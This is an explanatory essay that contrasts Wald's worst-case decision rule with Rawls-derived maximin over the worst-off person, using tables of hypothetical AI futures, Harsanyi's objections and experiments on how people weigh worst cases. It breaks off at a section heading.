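# Maximin over the worst-off person and maximin over the worst world-state in ranking AI outcomes

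## Two different rules called maximin

Maximin is short for the Latin *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the smallest values. The name is used for two rules. The first, from the mathematical statistics of the 1930s and 1940s, is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It selects the available act whose worst possible result is best. The second, from political philosophy, is a rule for judging how benefits are distributed among people. It ranks one arrangement above another when the worst-off people in the first are better off than the worst-off people in the second.

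The difference matters for artificial intelligence because the possible futures vary so widely. Some researchers think advanced AI could end in human extinction, others expect abundance, and no one has probabilities that all sides accept. Someone who proposes to "judge by the worst case" may mean the worst possible future or the worst-off person within a given future, and these readings can favour different policies.

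### Acts, world-states and well-being levels

The plain vocabulary of decision theory owes much to the statistician Leonard Savage. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a history of how economists arrived at their present account of rational choice, describes a 1951 review in which Savage explained the subject using the example of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is an act, and whether it will rain is a fact the person does not know. Together they determine the consequence, such as being dry but encumbered. An act can be of any size. Savage was willing to treat a person's choice of maxims for a whole life as a single act, and a government's decision to license a new AI system is an act in the same sense.

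Moral choice has the same structure, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Acts, states, and outcomes* points out, except that what counts is the ethical value of the outcome and not the chooser's own gain. The description of an outcome therefore has to cover everybody. A world-state, or outcome, is a complete way things might turn out, with everyone who exists in it and how well each of them fares. If licensing the system leads to a future in which only Ann, Ben and Cal live, that future with their three lives in it is one world-state. (Savage used the similar phrase "states of the world" for the unknown facts, such as rain. Those are "circumstances" here.)

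A person's well-being level is a number representing how good their whole life is for them. If Ann is at 60 and Ben is at 20, Ann's life is better for her than Ben's is for him. A life is worth living if it is above the neutral level, which is set at 0, and not worth living if it is below. Cal, at −10, has a life not worth living. The total value of a world-state is the sum of the well-being levels of everyone in it. If Ann, Ben and Cal are the only people in it, the total is 60 + 20 − 10 = 70.

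The total and the minimum are calculated from the same lives, but either can change without the other. If Ann's level rises to 600, the total rises to 610, while the lowest level stays at −10. Finding the worst-off person requires only knowing who is worse off than whom, whereas adding levels requires assuming that ten points for Ann are worth as much as ten points for Cal. When populations differ in size, the ranking by total also depends on where zero is set.

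### Wald's rule for choice under uncertainty

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, first put the decision rule forward in 1939 and gave it its full form in a book eleven years later. One of the examples in Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, is an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of goods without knowing what share of them is defective. A wrong decision costs something, and so does every test. Wald added the expected loss from wrong decisions to the expected cost of testing and called the sum the risk, r(F, δ). Here F is the true state of affairs, which the inspector does not know, and δ is the inspector's whole procedure for testing and deciding. A procedure δ₀ is a minimax solution if its greatest risk is no larger than the greatest risk of any other procedure:

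max over F of r(F, δ₀) ≤ max over F of r(F, δ), for every δ.

Wald counted losses and so minimised a maximum. Count gains instead, and the same idea becomes maximising a minimum.

The argument for the rule is that it works without probabilities. Wald accepted that if the inspector knew how often each share of defectives occurs, the procedure with the lowest average risk could count as the best one. Where no such distribution exists, or the inspector does not know it, he called minimax "a reasonable solution". He compared the situation to a game against Nature. Nature is not trying to hurt anyone, but since the player cannot know Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to play as if it were. Giocoli calls this defence timid, which seems fair. Savage had doubts about the rule but found a better defence. He thought that a single person always has some beliefs about what is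 likely and can use them, but that a group that must act together may have no way of settling whose beliefs should count. This makes a rule without probabilities attractive to such a group.

The political philosopher John Rawls illustrates the rule with a small table in the 1999 revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. The figures are gains in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
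|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin picks d3, since d3 yields a gain of at least 500 dollars whatever happens. Suppose the chooser learns that circumstance 1 has a probability of 10 per cent and that the others have 45 per cent each. The expected gain is 680 dollars from d3, 830 from d1 and 865 from d2. Ranking the decisions by expected gain reverses the maximin ranking, because maximin gives a loss with a 10 per cent probability the same weight as a certain one.

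World-state maximin is easy to confuse with a rule based on regret. When Savage restated Wald's principle, he measured loss as the shortfall from the best result available in the same circumstance, which later writers usually call regret. World-state maximin uses the results themselves. Minimising the greatest regret also picks d3 in this table, but in some other tables it picks a different option from maximin.

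Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, restates Wald's rule in general terms as valuing each prospect by its worst possible final outcome and choosing a prospect with the highest value. He separates risk, where there is an objective basis for estimating probabilities, from uncertainty, where there is none. Hardly anyone defends the rule for risk, because it would have people accept almost any sacrifice to make the worst outcome less bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

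### Rawls's difference principle

The rule about people entered modern philosophy as part of a theory of social justice. Rawls's difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, explains that a society must adopt the economic system under which its least advantaged class does better than under any other feasible system. Large inequalities can pass this test if the people at the bottom gain from them.

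Rawls measured primary goods rather than well-being. Primary goods are all-purpose means such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the difference principle governs only income, wealth, and positions of power and office. His least advantaged are a class rather than a single person. At first he suggested identifying them by the income of unskilled workers or by half the median income, and he later specified that they take a full part in social cooperation. The care of people with severe disabilities falls under other principles. The difference principle also applies only to the basic structure of society, his term for its major institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. Even there, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

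Rawls knew that the principle looks odd outside that setting. He conceded that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied in part that he did not intend the principle for such abstract possibilities, since the prospects of the best-off and worst-off tend to move together in a society with equal liberties and open positions. A world-state in which an AI system has reshaped or ended human life is very far from such a society.

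Individual maximin, the rule that ranks world-states by the well-being level of their worst-off person, therefore derives from Rawls's principle but is not a view he held. It replaces a class with a person, primary goods with a whole life's well-being, and a society's basic institutions with everything that happens. Gustafsson treats the change from primary goods to well-being as harmless shorthand, and for his purposes it is. The change matters for AI futures because well-being, unlike an index of income and office, has a level below which a life is not worth living.

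The economist Amartya Sen first stated the ranking exactly in 1970, and in the same book he suggested a refinement, leximin, that breaks ties. Suppose one world-state has people at 10, 20 and 90, and another has people at 10, 40 and 50. Individual maximin ranks them as equal because the lowest level in each is 10. Leximin then compares the next lowest levels, 20 and 40, and ranks the second world-state higher, even though its total is lower (100 against 120).

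### How the original position joins the two rules

The two rules became entangled through Rawls's best-known device, the original position. In this thought experiment, people choose the principles that will govern their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do not know their own characteristics, their social circumstances or their idea of a good life. Each person tries to secure the best terms for themselves, but none of them can tell which terms those are, so the choice is impartial.

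Suppose such a person compares two societies. In one, the available positions are worth 10, 50 and 90; in the other, 30, 35 and 40. If he already knew his place, he would see these as different people's shares. Behind the veil he doesn't know it, so they are possible results of his own choice, and Wald's rule applies. His worst possible result is 10 in the unequal society and 30 in the more equal one. The rule therefore favours the more equal society, which is also the one whose worst-off person is better off. Rawls made this connection when he said that his principles are those a person would choose for a society in which "his enemy is to assign him his place".

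Rawls called the comparison with maximin only a "heuristic device", and said the parties have no enemy and should not reason as if they had one. He also came to think that the decision rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is a rival scheme that guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, then maximises average utility above that floor. The worst position in such a society would be tolerable, so fear of ending up there gives little reason to reject the scheme. Rawls therefore needed further arguments against it, chiefly that the difference principle satisfies reciprocity, because the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off.

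Gustafsson gives a different argument against the connection. He imagines a choice between two basic structures for a society of two people, Alice and Bob. Under structure A, one of them gets 5 and the other gets 1, and each has an equal objective chance of getting the 5. Under structure B, each gets 2 for certain. A version of the difference principle that ranks structures by the expected level of the worst-off person favors B, because that level is 2 under B and 1 under A. But Alice and Bob each have an expected level of 3 under A and only 2 under B. A party behind the veil can see this without guessing which of them he is, so he would reject a principle that favors B. The argument fails only for someone so averse to risk that he applies Wald's rule even when he knows the odds, an attitude that Rawls thought irrational.

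In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, an article for economists, Rawls (1974) wrote that the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to give reasons for the criterion that were completely independent of the rule. A person can hold one without the other. For example, a keen gambler can believe that taxes should favour the poor, and someone who insures against everything may have no view about distribution.

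### Three conditions, and their use against catastrophe

Rawls did not think that the decision rule suits uncertainty in general, and he said so plainly. Nor did he simply stipulate that the parties would follow it, a misreading that Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, corrects. He argued that the rule becomes plausible in situations with three features, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

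- The chooser has no knowledge of probabilities, or only very insecure knowledge.
- The chooser cares very little for gains above the minimum that the maximin choice guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

He thought the original position has all of them to a high degree. The veil keeps people from knowing the likelihoods. His own principles secure a satisfactory minimum, which people would not want to jeopardise for extra income. The principle of utility might, under some conditions, permit serious losses of liberty, if not slavery or serfdom.

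An example that Rawls gives against the rule shows what happens when the features are absent. One option yields 0 in the first circumstance and n in the second; the other yields 1/n in the first and 1 in the second. Since 1/n is always more than 0, maximin favours the second option however large n becomes. At n = 1,000, the chooser gives up a possible gain of 1,000 to guarantee a thousandth of a unit. That is absurd if the units are dollars, because the forgone gain matters and ending with nothing is bearable. It is no longer absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if the chooser needs 1/n to stay alive.

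Rawls later held that the missing probabilities play a minor role, and that the argument depends mainly on the acceptable minimum and the unacceptable alternatives. Critics have asked how high this minimum is supposed to be. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, defends the argument and replies that the critics have misidentified the minimum the parties seek, which is neither a level of primary goods nor something the difference principle supplies. The economist John Harsanyi rejected the decision rule altogether.

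The conditions were also applied to environmental policy. Governments and treaties had adopted a "precautionary principle" without agreeing on what it meant. In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed that its defensible core is maximin where Rawls's three conditions hold. He illustrated this with a choice between an option that brings either 100 dollars or a bullet and one that brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds and no great need of the extra 50 dollars should avoid the risk of the bullet. He argued that climate change also meets the conditions, because the complexity of the climate system leaves the size and timing of the damage uncertain, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the large cost of stabilising emissions.

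Gardiner restricted the rule to realistic outcomes, a limit that Rawls's setting had not needed. Without a limit like this, the rule gives no guidance, because someone can imagine a catastrophe following from any act, including the precaution. But judging which threats are realistic looks a lot like estimating their probability roughly, so the restriction brings back a little of the reliance on probability that the rule was supposed to avoid.

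Others doubt that the conditions capture precaution at all. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better match. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the wish to avoid risk supports both the difference principle and the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. That fits Rawls's later view of which conditions matter. Defenders of caution about AI often appeal to the absence of agreed probabilities. If the 2023 argument is right, they should put more weight on how bad the worst outcomes are and how little anyone needs the gains.

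### Ordering outcomes and ordering acts

Write w(i, x) for the well-being level of person i in world-state x. Individual maximin then ranks x at least as high as y when

min over i of w(i, x) ≥ min over i of w(i, y).

Individual maximin ranks outcomes without using acts or probabilities. A person who knew exactly what each act would lead to could use it directly, but anyone else needs a further rule for ranking acts. One candidate ranks acts by the expected well-being level of the worst-off person. Another applies Wald's rule, which gives what Gustafsson calls the strict maximin version of the difference principle and this report calls strict double maximin. It ranks an act by the lowest well-being level of any person in any world-state the act might produce.

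Wald's rule has the opposite gap. It orders acts, but only once somebody has said which outcomes are worse than which. In Wald's own work that ranking came from the losses of a statistician, in Rawls's table from money, and in the original position from shares of primary goods. World-state maximin, or catastrophe maximin, fills the gap with total value. It ranks act a at least as high as act b when

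min over x of T(x) ≥ min over y of T(y),

where x runs over the world-states that a might produce, y over those that b might produce, and T(x) is the sum of w(i, x) over everyone in x. The choice of total value is a separate moral assumption, and Wald's rule does nothing to support it. It does have the convenience of yielding a figure for every world-state with a finite population, including one with no people, whose total is zero and which has no worst-off person to rank it by.

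The two rules choose different acts in the Alice and Bob example. The total is 6 in every world-state under structure A and 4 under B, so world-state maximin selects A. The lowest level that either person might reach is 1 under A and 2 under B, so strict double maximin selects B. Both rules follow Wald in judging each act by its worst case. They disagree only because world-state maximin adds the two people's levels together, while strict double maximin uses the lower of the two.

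## How the two rules rank the same AI futures

The disagreement about Alice and Bob also arises when we rank whole futures. Suppose that advanced AI could lead to any of five world-states. The figures are illustrative and count only future people, so they exclude anything that happens to people alive now.

In future E, humanity goes extinct, so no future people exist. In M, ten billion people have modest lives at +5, slightly above neutral. In F, AI brings abundance and almost all of ten billion people are at +80, but one million are at −90. In D, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, and ten billion people live under it at −10. In H, ten billion people are at −90.

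| Future | Who lives in it | Total value (billions) | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9.999 billion at +80, 1 million at −90 | 799.83 | −90 |
| M | 10 billion at +5 | 50 | +5 |
| E | nobody | 0 | none |
| D | 10 billion at −10 | −100 | −10 |
| H | 10 billion at −90 | −900 | −90 |

Ranking the futures by total value gives the order F, M, E, D, H. The million people in misery barely affect F's place, since they take only 0.09 billion from a sum of 799.92 billion.

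Individual maximin uses only the last column. It ranks M first, D second, and F and H tied at the bottom. E has no entry in that column, so its rank under individual maximin is a separate problem, but the comparisons below don't depend on it.

The two rules rank M, D and H in the same order. In each of these futures, all ten billion people are equally well off, so the total is the lowest level multiplied by ten billion. Among the futures that contain people, the rules disagree only about where F ranks, because F is the only one in which a small group is much worse off than the rest.

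### Dictatorship or abundance with a miserable minority

D and F each contain ten billion people, so the two rules' disagreement about them does not depend on the puzzle of the empty world. A change from F to D would raise one million people by 80 points each and lower 9.999 billion people by 90 points each. For every person who gains, 9,999 lose, and afterwards nobody has a life worth living. Individual maximin still ranks D above F. It would do so even if F had only one person below +80 and that person were at −11.

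Total value also gives awkward rankings. If the two levels in F stay fixed while the number of miserable people grows, total value ranks F above M until about 4.4 billion people are at −90, and above D until about 5.3 billion are. Someone who objects to ranking D above F may not want a rule that accepts four billion terrible lives in exchange for abundance for the others either.

The total also depends on how bad misery is. If each of the million were at −1,000,000, F's total would be about −200 billion, below D's. Under individual maximin, the exact figure doesn't affect the order of D and F as long as it is below −10.

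Ranking M above F is easier to defend than ranking D above F. Every life in M is worth living, while F contains a million lives that are not. One can reasonably hold that no amount of abundance for other people makes up for those lives. But that doesn't support ranking D above F, because all ten billion lives in D fall below the neutral level. Individual maximin ranks both M and D above F for the same reason, that the worst-off person in each is better off than the worst-off person in F.

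The tie between F and H looks like a plain mistake. In H, 9.999 billion people are at −90 instead of the +80 they have in F, and nobody is better off. The strong Pareto principle from economics rules out such ties by ranking one outcome above another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Sen introduced leximin to satisfy this principle, as Mongin and Pivato (2021) recall in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*. The worst-off million people are at −90 in both F and H. The next person up is at +80 in F and −90 in H, so leximin ranks F higher.

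The leximin order of the peopled futures is therefore M, D, F, H. Leximin still ranks D above F, because it compares the worst-off people first, and they are at −10 in D and −90 in F. According to Gustafsson, Rawls accepted leximin in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* but wrote in the revised edition that the difference between the two criteria does not matter in practice. That may be true of the economic systems Rawls had in mind, but the difference does matter for F and H.

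Rawls treats the least advantaged as a class, whereas individual maximin considers a single person, and using a class would make a larger difference. Suppose one judges each future by the average level of its worst-off two million people. In F these are a million people at −90 and a million at +80, averaging −5, so F now ranks above D. Averaging over the worst-off three million gives F about 23 and ranks it above M as well. The verdict against F therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the worst-off. A narrow definition is not obviously wrong, since averaging over a wide group can obscure terrible lives by including tolerable ones, but it needs an argument.

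### A table of people and world-states

The comparisons so far assume we know which future will come. But most acts could lead to any of several world-states. A table can show an act's possible outcomes, with a row for each person and a column for each world-state. Mongin and Pivato use such a table for a society of two people that must choose between policies A and B. The numbers show how much money each person gains or loses relative to the same starting position.

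| | A, circumstance 1 | A, circumstance 2 | B, circumstance 1 | B, circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest | −1 | 5/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3/2 | 13/2 | 3 | 5 |

Person 1 can have bad luck, such as illness or job loss, but person 2 cannot. Policy A leaves things as they are. Policy B is a kind of insurance. Person 1 pays for part of it by giving up some income in good times, and person 2 pays for the rest.

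Strict double maximin looks for the lowest number anywhere under each policy. That is −1 for A and 1 for B, so it selects B. One could go row by row, noting each person's worst result under A (−1 and 5/2) and then taking the lower. Or one could go column by column, noting the lowest level in each circumstance (again −1 and 5/2, as it happens) and then taking the lower. The answer is bound to be the same, because the lowest entry of a table does not depend on the direction of the search:

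min over i of (min over x of w(i, x)) = min over x of (min over i of w(i, x)).

Strict double maximin combines Rawls's concern for the worst-off with Wald's concern for the worst case. The two can look like one idea because the calculation doesn't show which concern determines the ranking.

World-state maximin also selects B here, since the lowest total is 3/2 under A and 3 under B. The two rules disagree when one act could lead to M or F and another leads to D for certain. The lowest total is 50 billion for the uncertain act and −100 billion for the certain one, so world-state maximin selects the uncertain act. The lowest level anyone might have is −90 under the uncertain act and −10 under the certain one, so strict double maximin selects the guaranteed dictatorship, which eliminates any chance of F.

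### Ex ante and ex post maximin

Mongin and Pivato think it too crude to take the lowest entry of the whole table when society has reasonable statistics about the risk. Once probabilities are available, there are two ways to combine them with concern for the worst-off. The ex ante method works out each person's expected level and then takes the lowest of these expectations. The ex post method finds the lowest level in each world-state and then takes the expected value of these minimums. If p(x) is the probability of world-state x, the values are:

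ex ante: min over i of Σ p(x) w(i, x)

ex post: Σ p(x) min over i of w(i, x).

Suppose circumstance 1 has a probability of 3/10. Under A, person 1 expects 3/10 × (−1) + 7/10 × 4 = 5/2, and person 2 gets 5/2 in every circumstance, so the ex ante value of A is 5/2. Under B, person 1 expects 12/5 and person 2 gets 2, so the ex ante value of B is 2. The method therefore selects A.

The ex post method takes the expected value of the lowest levels. Under A these levels are −1 and 5/2, so their expected value is 3/10 × (−1) + 7/10 × 5/2 = 29/20. Under B they are 1 and 2, with an expected value of 34/20, so the method selects B.

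The two methods treat A differently because both people have the same expectation, 5/2, but their outcomes turn out unequal. If the bad luck comes, one of them loses 1 while the other still gains 5/2, and that gap affects only the ex post value. The ex post value can never be higher than the ex ante value, because the lowest level in every world-state is no higher than either person's level. The expected value of the lowest level is therefore no higher than either person's expectation, including the lower of the two.

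The methods also respond differently to the probability of circumstance 1. The ex ante method selects A whenever that probability is below 40 per cent, while the ex post method selects A only when it is below 20 per cent. Strict double maximin selects B at any probability above zero.

Mongin and Pivato prove that the ex post version is more egalitarian in a precise sense, but they think it misses something, which might be the fairness of giving each person a chance. Suppose an indivisible prize can go to Ann or Ben. Giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it both leave one person with nothing, so the ex post method ranks them equal. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, and the ex ante method ranks it higher because it gives Ben a chance. Mongin and Pivato recommend a weighted average of the ex ante and ex post values. With the policies above, such an average selects A if the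 ex ante value has more than a third of the weight, and B if it has less.

The ex ante method has a problem with distant futures that does not arise with two people who are certain to exist. As Gustafsson points out in a discussion of later generations, a person's expected well-being requires a level for that person in every possible outcome, and someone who is never born in one outcome might have no level there. F and M would probably contain different people. If so, hardly anyone has an expected well-being across the two futures, and the method has nothing to compare. The ex post method needs only the lowest level in each world-state, whoever has it, so it can handle F and M. It fails only when a possible world-state has no lowest level, as E does.

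### Gustafsson's three cases

Gustafsson's case of Alice and Bob has the same shape, with a coin toss as the uncertain circumstance.

| | A, heads | A, tails | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ex post method and strict double maximin both select B. The ex ante value is 3 for A and 2 for B, so only the ex ante version selects A, the structure that both people have reason to want before the toss. Gustafsson reads Rawls as holding the ex ante version, because Rawls states the principle in terms of people's expectations.

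The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve give an opposing argument, which supports the ex post version. If a person knows that they would choose B however the coin landed, they should choose B before it lands, because waiting adds nothing of moral importance. An egalitarian would choose (2, 2) over (5, 1) after heads and over (1, 5) after tails, so they should choose B beforehand. Gustafsson replies that this argument doesn't apply to the parties behind Rawls's veil, who are trying to advance their own interests and have no commitment to equality. That reply works for Rawls's parties, but someone who accepts individual maximin as an account of which outcomes are better is not behind a veil, and for that person the argument looks strong.

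Among the versions that look for the worst-off person, only strict double maximin has a problem with Gustafsson's second case. Structure A gives Alice and Bob 101 each with a probability of 99 per cent and 1 each with a probability of 1 per cent. Structure B gives Alice 2 and Bob 3 for certain. The lowest possible level is 1 under A and 2 under B, so strict double maximin selects B. Yet A is the equal structure, because Alice and Bob share the risk completely and each has an expected level of 100. Gustafsson says that favouring B in the name of justice confuses justice with aversion to risk. The ex ante and ex post methods both give A a value of 100 and B a value of 2. World-state maximin also selects B, because the lowest total is 2 under A and 5 under B. The problem therefore comes from Wald's rule and affects any rule that includes it.

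The third case depends on the timing of choices, and here the ex ante version does badly. A society first chooses between A and B. Under B, everyone gets 4. Under A, a fair coin decides whether Alice gets 9 and Bob 1 or the reverse, but after the toss the society may switch to giving everyone 3.

Before the toss, sticking with A has an ex ante value of 5, compared with 4 for B, so the society adopts A. After the toss, one person faces a certain 1, so the option of 3 each has the higher minimum. The society switches, and everyone ends with 3 when they could all have had 4 by choosing B at the start. If the society foresees the switch, it chooses B immediately and everyone gets 4, which is still less than the 5 each could have expected from sticking with A. One can avoid this by fixing the expectations at some privileged moment and holding society to the plan that was best then. Gustafsson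 objects that there is no good reason to privilege any particular moment, because societies have no exact founding date and generations overlap.

The ex post version and strict double maximin do not reverse their rankings in this case. Both select B at the start, because its lowest level is 4 and the alternative's is 1, and both would choose 3 each after the toss. As in the first case, their drawback is that everyone could have expected more.

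### Harsanyi's counterexamples

The best-known attack on maximin, Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), came before these distinctions were in common use. Harsanyi argued against both the decision rule and the distributive rule. One group of his examples bears on the decision rule and the other on the distributive rule.

A person in New York receives two job offers. One is dull, badly paid and in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it means flying there the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Wald's rule for choice under uncertainty therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, because each could end in disaster.

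Harsanyi objected that maximin is discontinuous, because a possibility with a tiny probability can determine the whole decision but has no effect once that probability falls to zero. He granted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility would give advice that is equally good or nearly so. Where maximin and expected utility disagree, he thought expected utility was always the reasonable guide.

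The job example involves only one person, so it raises no question of distribution. It counts against world-state maximin and strict double maximin, which both rely on Wald's rule, but not against individual maximin as a ranking of outcomes. It also does not refute Rawls, who limited the decision rule to special conditions. Two of his three conditions fail here, because the traveller can look up how often planes crash and cares a great deal about the better job.

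Mongin and Pivato find the exchange between Rawls and Harsanyi "fairly crude in retrospect", because both men wrote as if one had to choose between the worst case and a single probability distribution. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) later proposed a rule between these two, called min-of-means. The chooser starts with a range of probability distributions, works out the expected value of an act under each, and judges the act by the lowest. This rule is the same as maximin if the range includes every possible distribution, and the same as ordinary expected value if it contains just one.

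Suppose nobody knows the probability of bad luck in the choice between insurance and no insurance, but everyone accepts that it lies between 5 and 15 per cent. The lowest ex post value within that range is 1.975 for policy A and 1.85 for policy B, so the rule selects A. If the range extends to 30 per cent, the rule selects B. A cautious chooser who lacks exact probabilities therefore need not act as though disaster were certain. The same formula can apply to people, with weights in place of probabilities. Judging F by its worst-off two million people uses the formula this way, because it limits the weight any single person can have.

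Harsanyi's other examples involve no uncertainty. In the first, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. Patient B has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the drug should go to B, who is less fortunate, but that common sense favors A. In the second, society has a surplus that can pay either for advanced mathematics teaching for someone with an exceptional gift or for training that would very slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. In the third, an enormously expensive treatment would bring a person with such a disability a tiny improvement, but paying for it would deprive many able people of all higher education.

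Harsanyi's antibiotic example is less decisive when the numbers stand for whole lives. Suppose A's life is worth 80 with the drug and 30 without it, while the life of B, the cancer patient, is worth 26 with it and 25 without. The lowest level is 25 if A gets the drug and 26 if B does, so individual maximin gives it to B, as Harsanyi says. But if A is young and dying now would leave A's whole life at 20, the lowest level is 20 if B gets the drug and 25 if A does, so individual maximin gives it to A. Harsanyi's conclusion requires the cancer patient's whole life to be worse than A's would be if A died of pneumonia, and his description does not guarantee that.

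The education and treatment examples have no such gap. They count against individual maximin and against strict double maximin, which is the same rule when there is no uncertainty. They don't count against world-state maximin, because it compares totals when each act has only one possible outcome, and so gives the utilitarian answers Harsanyi recommends.

Rawls knew that his principle had implications of this kind and, according to Harsanyi, regarded them as morally desirable. He appealed to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means, arguing that denying something to B because A would benefit more treats B as a means to a larger sum. Harsanyi found this reading forced, because using someone as a means involves using their body, faculties or perhaps property, whereas B merely fails to receive resources to which B had no prior claim. He added that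 if overriding B's small need for the sake of A's great one treats B as a mere means, then overriding A's great need for the sake of B's small one must do so to A even more. This seems right, at least when B's gain is as slight as in Harsanyi's example.

Rawls also argued more generally that every theory is probably mistaken somewhere, and that the important thing is to learn how often and how far it is wrong. Harsanyi accepted this for matters of detail, and even thought the two theories would give much the same practical advice in most situations. But he said that his examples concern the basic principle, and that one can compare theories only where they differ.

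The choice between D and F is one of those places, and it is a fairer test than Harsanyi's examples because the people at the bottom have a great deal at stake. Under D, each of the million would rise from −90 to −10, gaining nearly as much as each of the others would lose by falling from +80 to −10. If people are compared one pair at a time, the case for D is respectable, since many would say that the person at −90 has the stronger complaint. But 9,999 people have the weaker complaint for each person who has the stronger one. A defender of individual maximin has to say that weaker complaints never add up to outweigh a stronger one. Some people believe this about headaches and deaths, but it is much harder to believe when the weaker complaint is the loss of a life worth living.

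### How people actually attend to the worst case

Harsanyi repeatedly appealed to common sense, and psychologists can at least check what people do. In a 2016 *PNAS* study, the social psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues tested whether the same person treats the worst case alike when dividing money among others and when gambling for themselves. Kameda's 2020 Japanese article on behavioural economics, *行動科学の視点から見た行動経済学*, describes how the experiments worked.

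Each participant answered 40 distribution problems and 40 gambling problems. Each problem offered three options, each made up of three amounts of money. One option had the highest minimum, one had the smallest spread, and one had the largest total. In the distribution problems, the three amounts went to three strangers in a different experiment in another room, and the participant's own pay was unaffected. In the gambling problems, the participant would receive one of the three amounts, each with probability one third. The experimenters paid out the results in cash.

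The screen hid the amounts behind boxes labeled low, middle and high. Participants could see an amount only while the cursor was over its box, so the experimenters could record what each person looked at and in what order.

To describe the choices, they used a formula that gives an option the value

α × (lowest amount) + (1 − α) × (sum of the three amounts),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight a person gives to the minimum. Imagine one option with amounts of 30, 40 and 50 and another with 10, 60 and 110. The sums are 120 and 180, and the formula favours the safer option for anyone whose α is above 0.75. This model fitted the choices in both tasks better than two standard models of attitudes to risk did, one of which trades the average against the variance.

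People differed widely in α, but each person's α in one task correlated strongly with their α in the other. Those who maximised the minimum for strangers avoided risky gambles for themselves, while those who maximised the total took bigger risks. Attention varied much less. In both tasks, participants of every type focused most on the lowest amount just before deciding. A brain-imaging experiment linked concern for the minimum to activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which is active when people imagine a situation from another person's point of view or from their own at another time.

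The results show a psychological link between the two maximins, which is weaker than showing that they are one principle. Participants who chose the largest total also checked the lowest amount, but gave it little weight. Kameda calls the pull towards the worst-off position a cognitive bias and suggests that it comes from the long use of sharing as insurance. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, share roots and fruit mostly with kin but share game with the whole village, and even a good hunter comes home with nothing on nearly half of all trips. If the bias grew out of pooling such risks, it may be a poor guide where people don't pool them.

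*From risk to fairness* (Kappes, Kahane and Crockett, 2016), a commentary on the study, raises further doubts. The options differed only modestly in total welfare, so the experiment does not show what people would do if a slight gain for the worst-off meant a huge loss for everybody else. The imaging could not establish that the same neurons handle both kinds of choice. Although most participants used similar strategies in the two tasks, they were significantly more likely to follow maximin when distributing to others than when gambling for themselves. Kappes and colleagues suggest that people may give the worst outcome more weight when someone else will bear it.

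A later experiment by Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018) fits that suggestion badly. Participants chose gambles on behalf of one anonymous person. Concern about the worst outcome affected these choices and their choices for themselves equally, and on the whole they were closer to neutral about risk when choosing for the other person. The extra caution in the 2016 study may therefore have less to do with deciding for others than with dividing something among several people. If so, ordinary people already distinguish a bad chance for one person from a bad share for one person among many, which is roughly the distinction between the two maximin rules.

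Later work also bears on why people avoid unequal divisions. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, participants dividing money among others passed over the option with the largest total 73.2 per cent of the time, and the size of the minimum explained their choices better than the spread did. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants could let one person suffer a large share of harm or assign a greater total to a group so that nobody suffered as much. They chose the group in 59 per cent of trials on average. This pattern of choice leads from F to D, but it appeared here in a mild form, with harm measured in seconds and only a modest majority of choices favouring the group.

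None of these experiments settles how people would rank the five futures, because the ranking depends on whether the second term of the formula for α uses the sum of people's levels or the average. For ten billion people, the formula with the sum ranks D above F only if α is within about a ten-billionth of 1. With the average, it ranks D above F for anyone whose α is above 0.53. The experiments can't be used to distinguish the two versions, because with three recipients the sum is always three times the average.

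## Where a world with no people ranks

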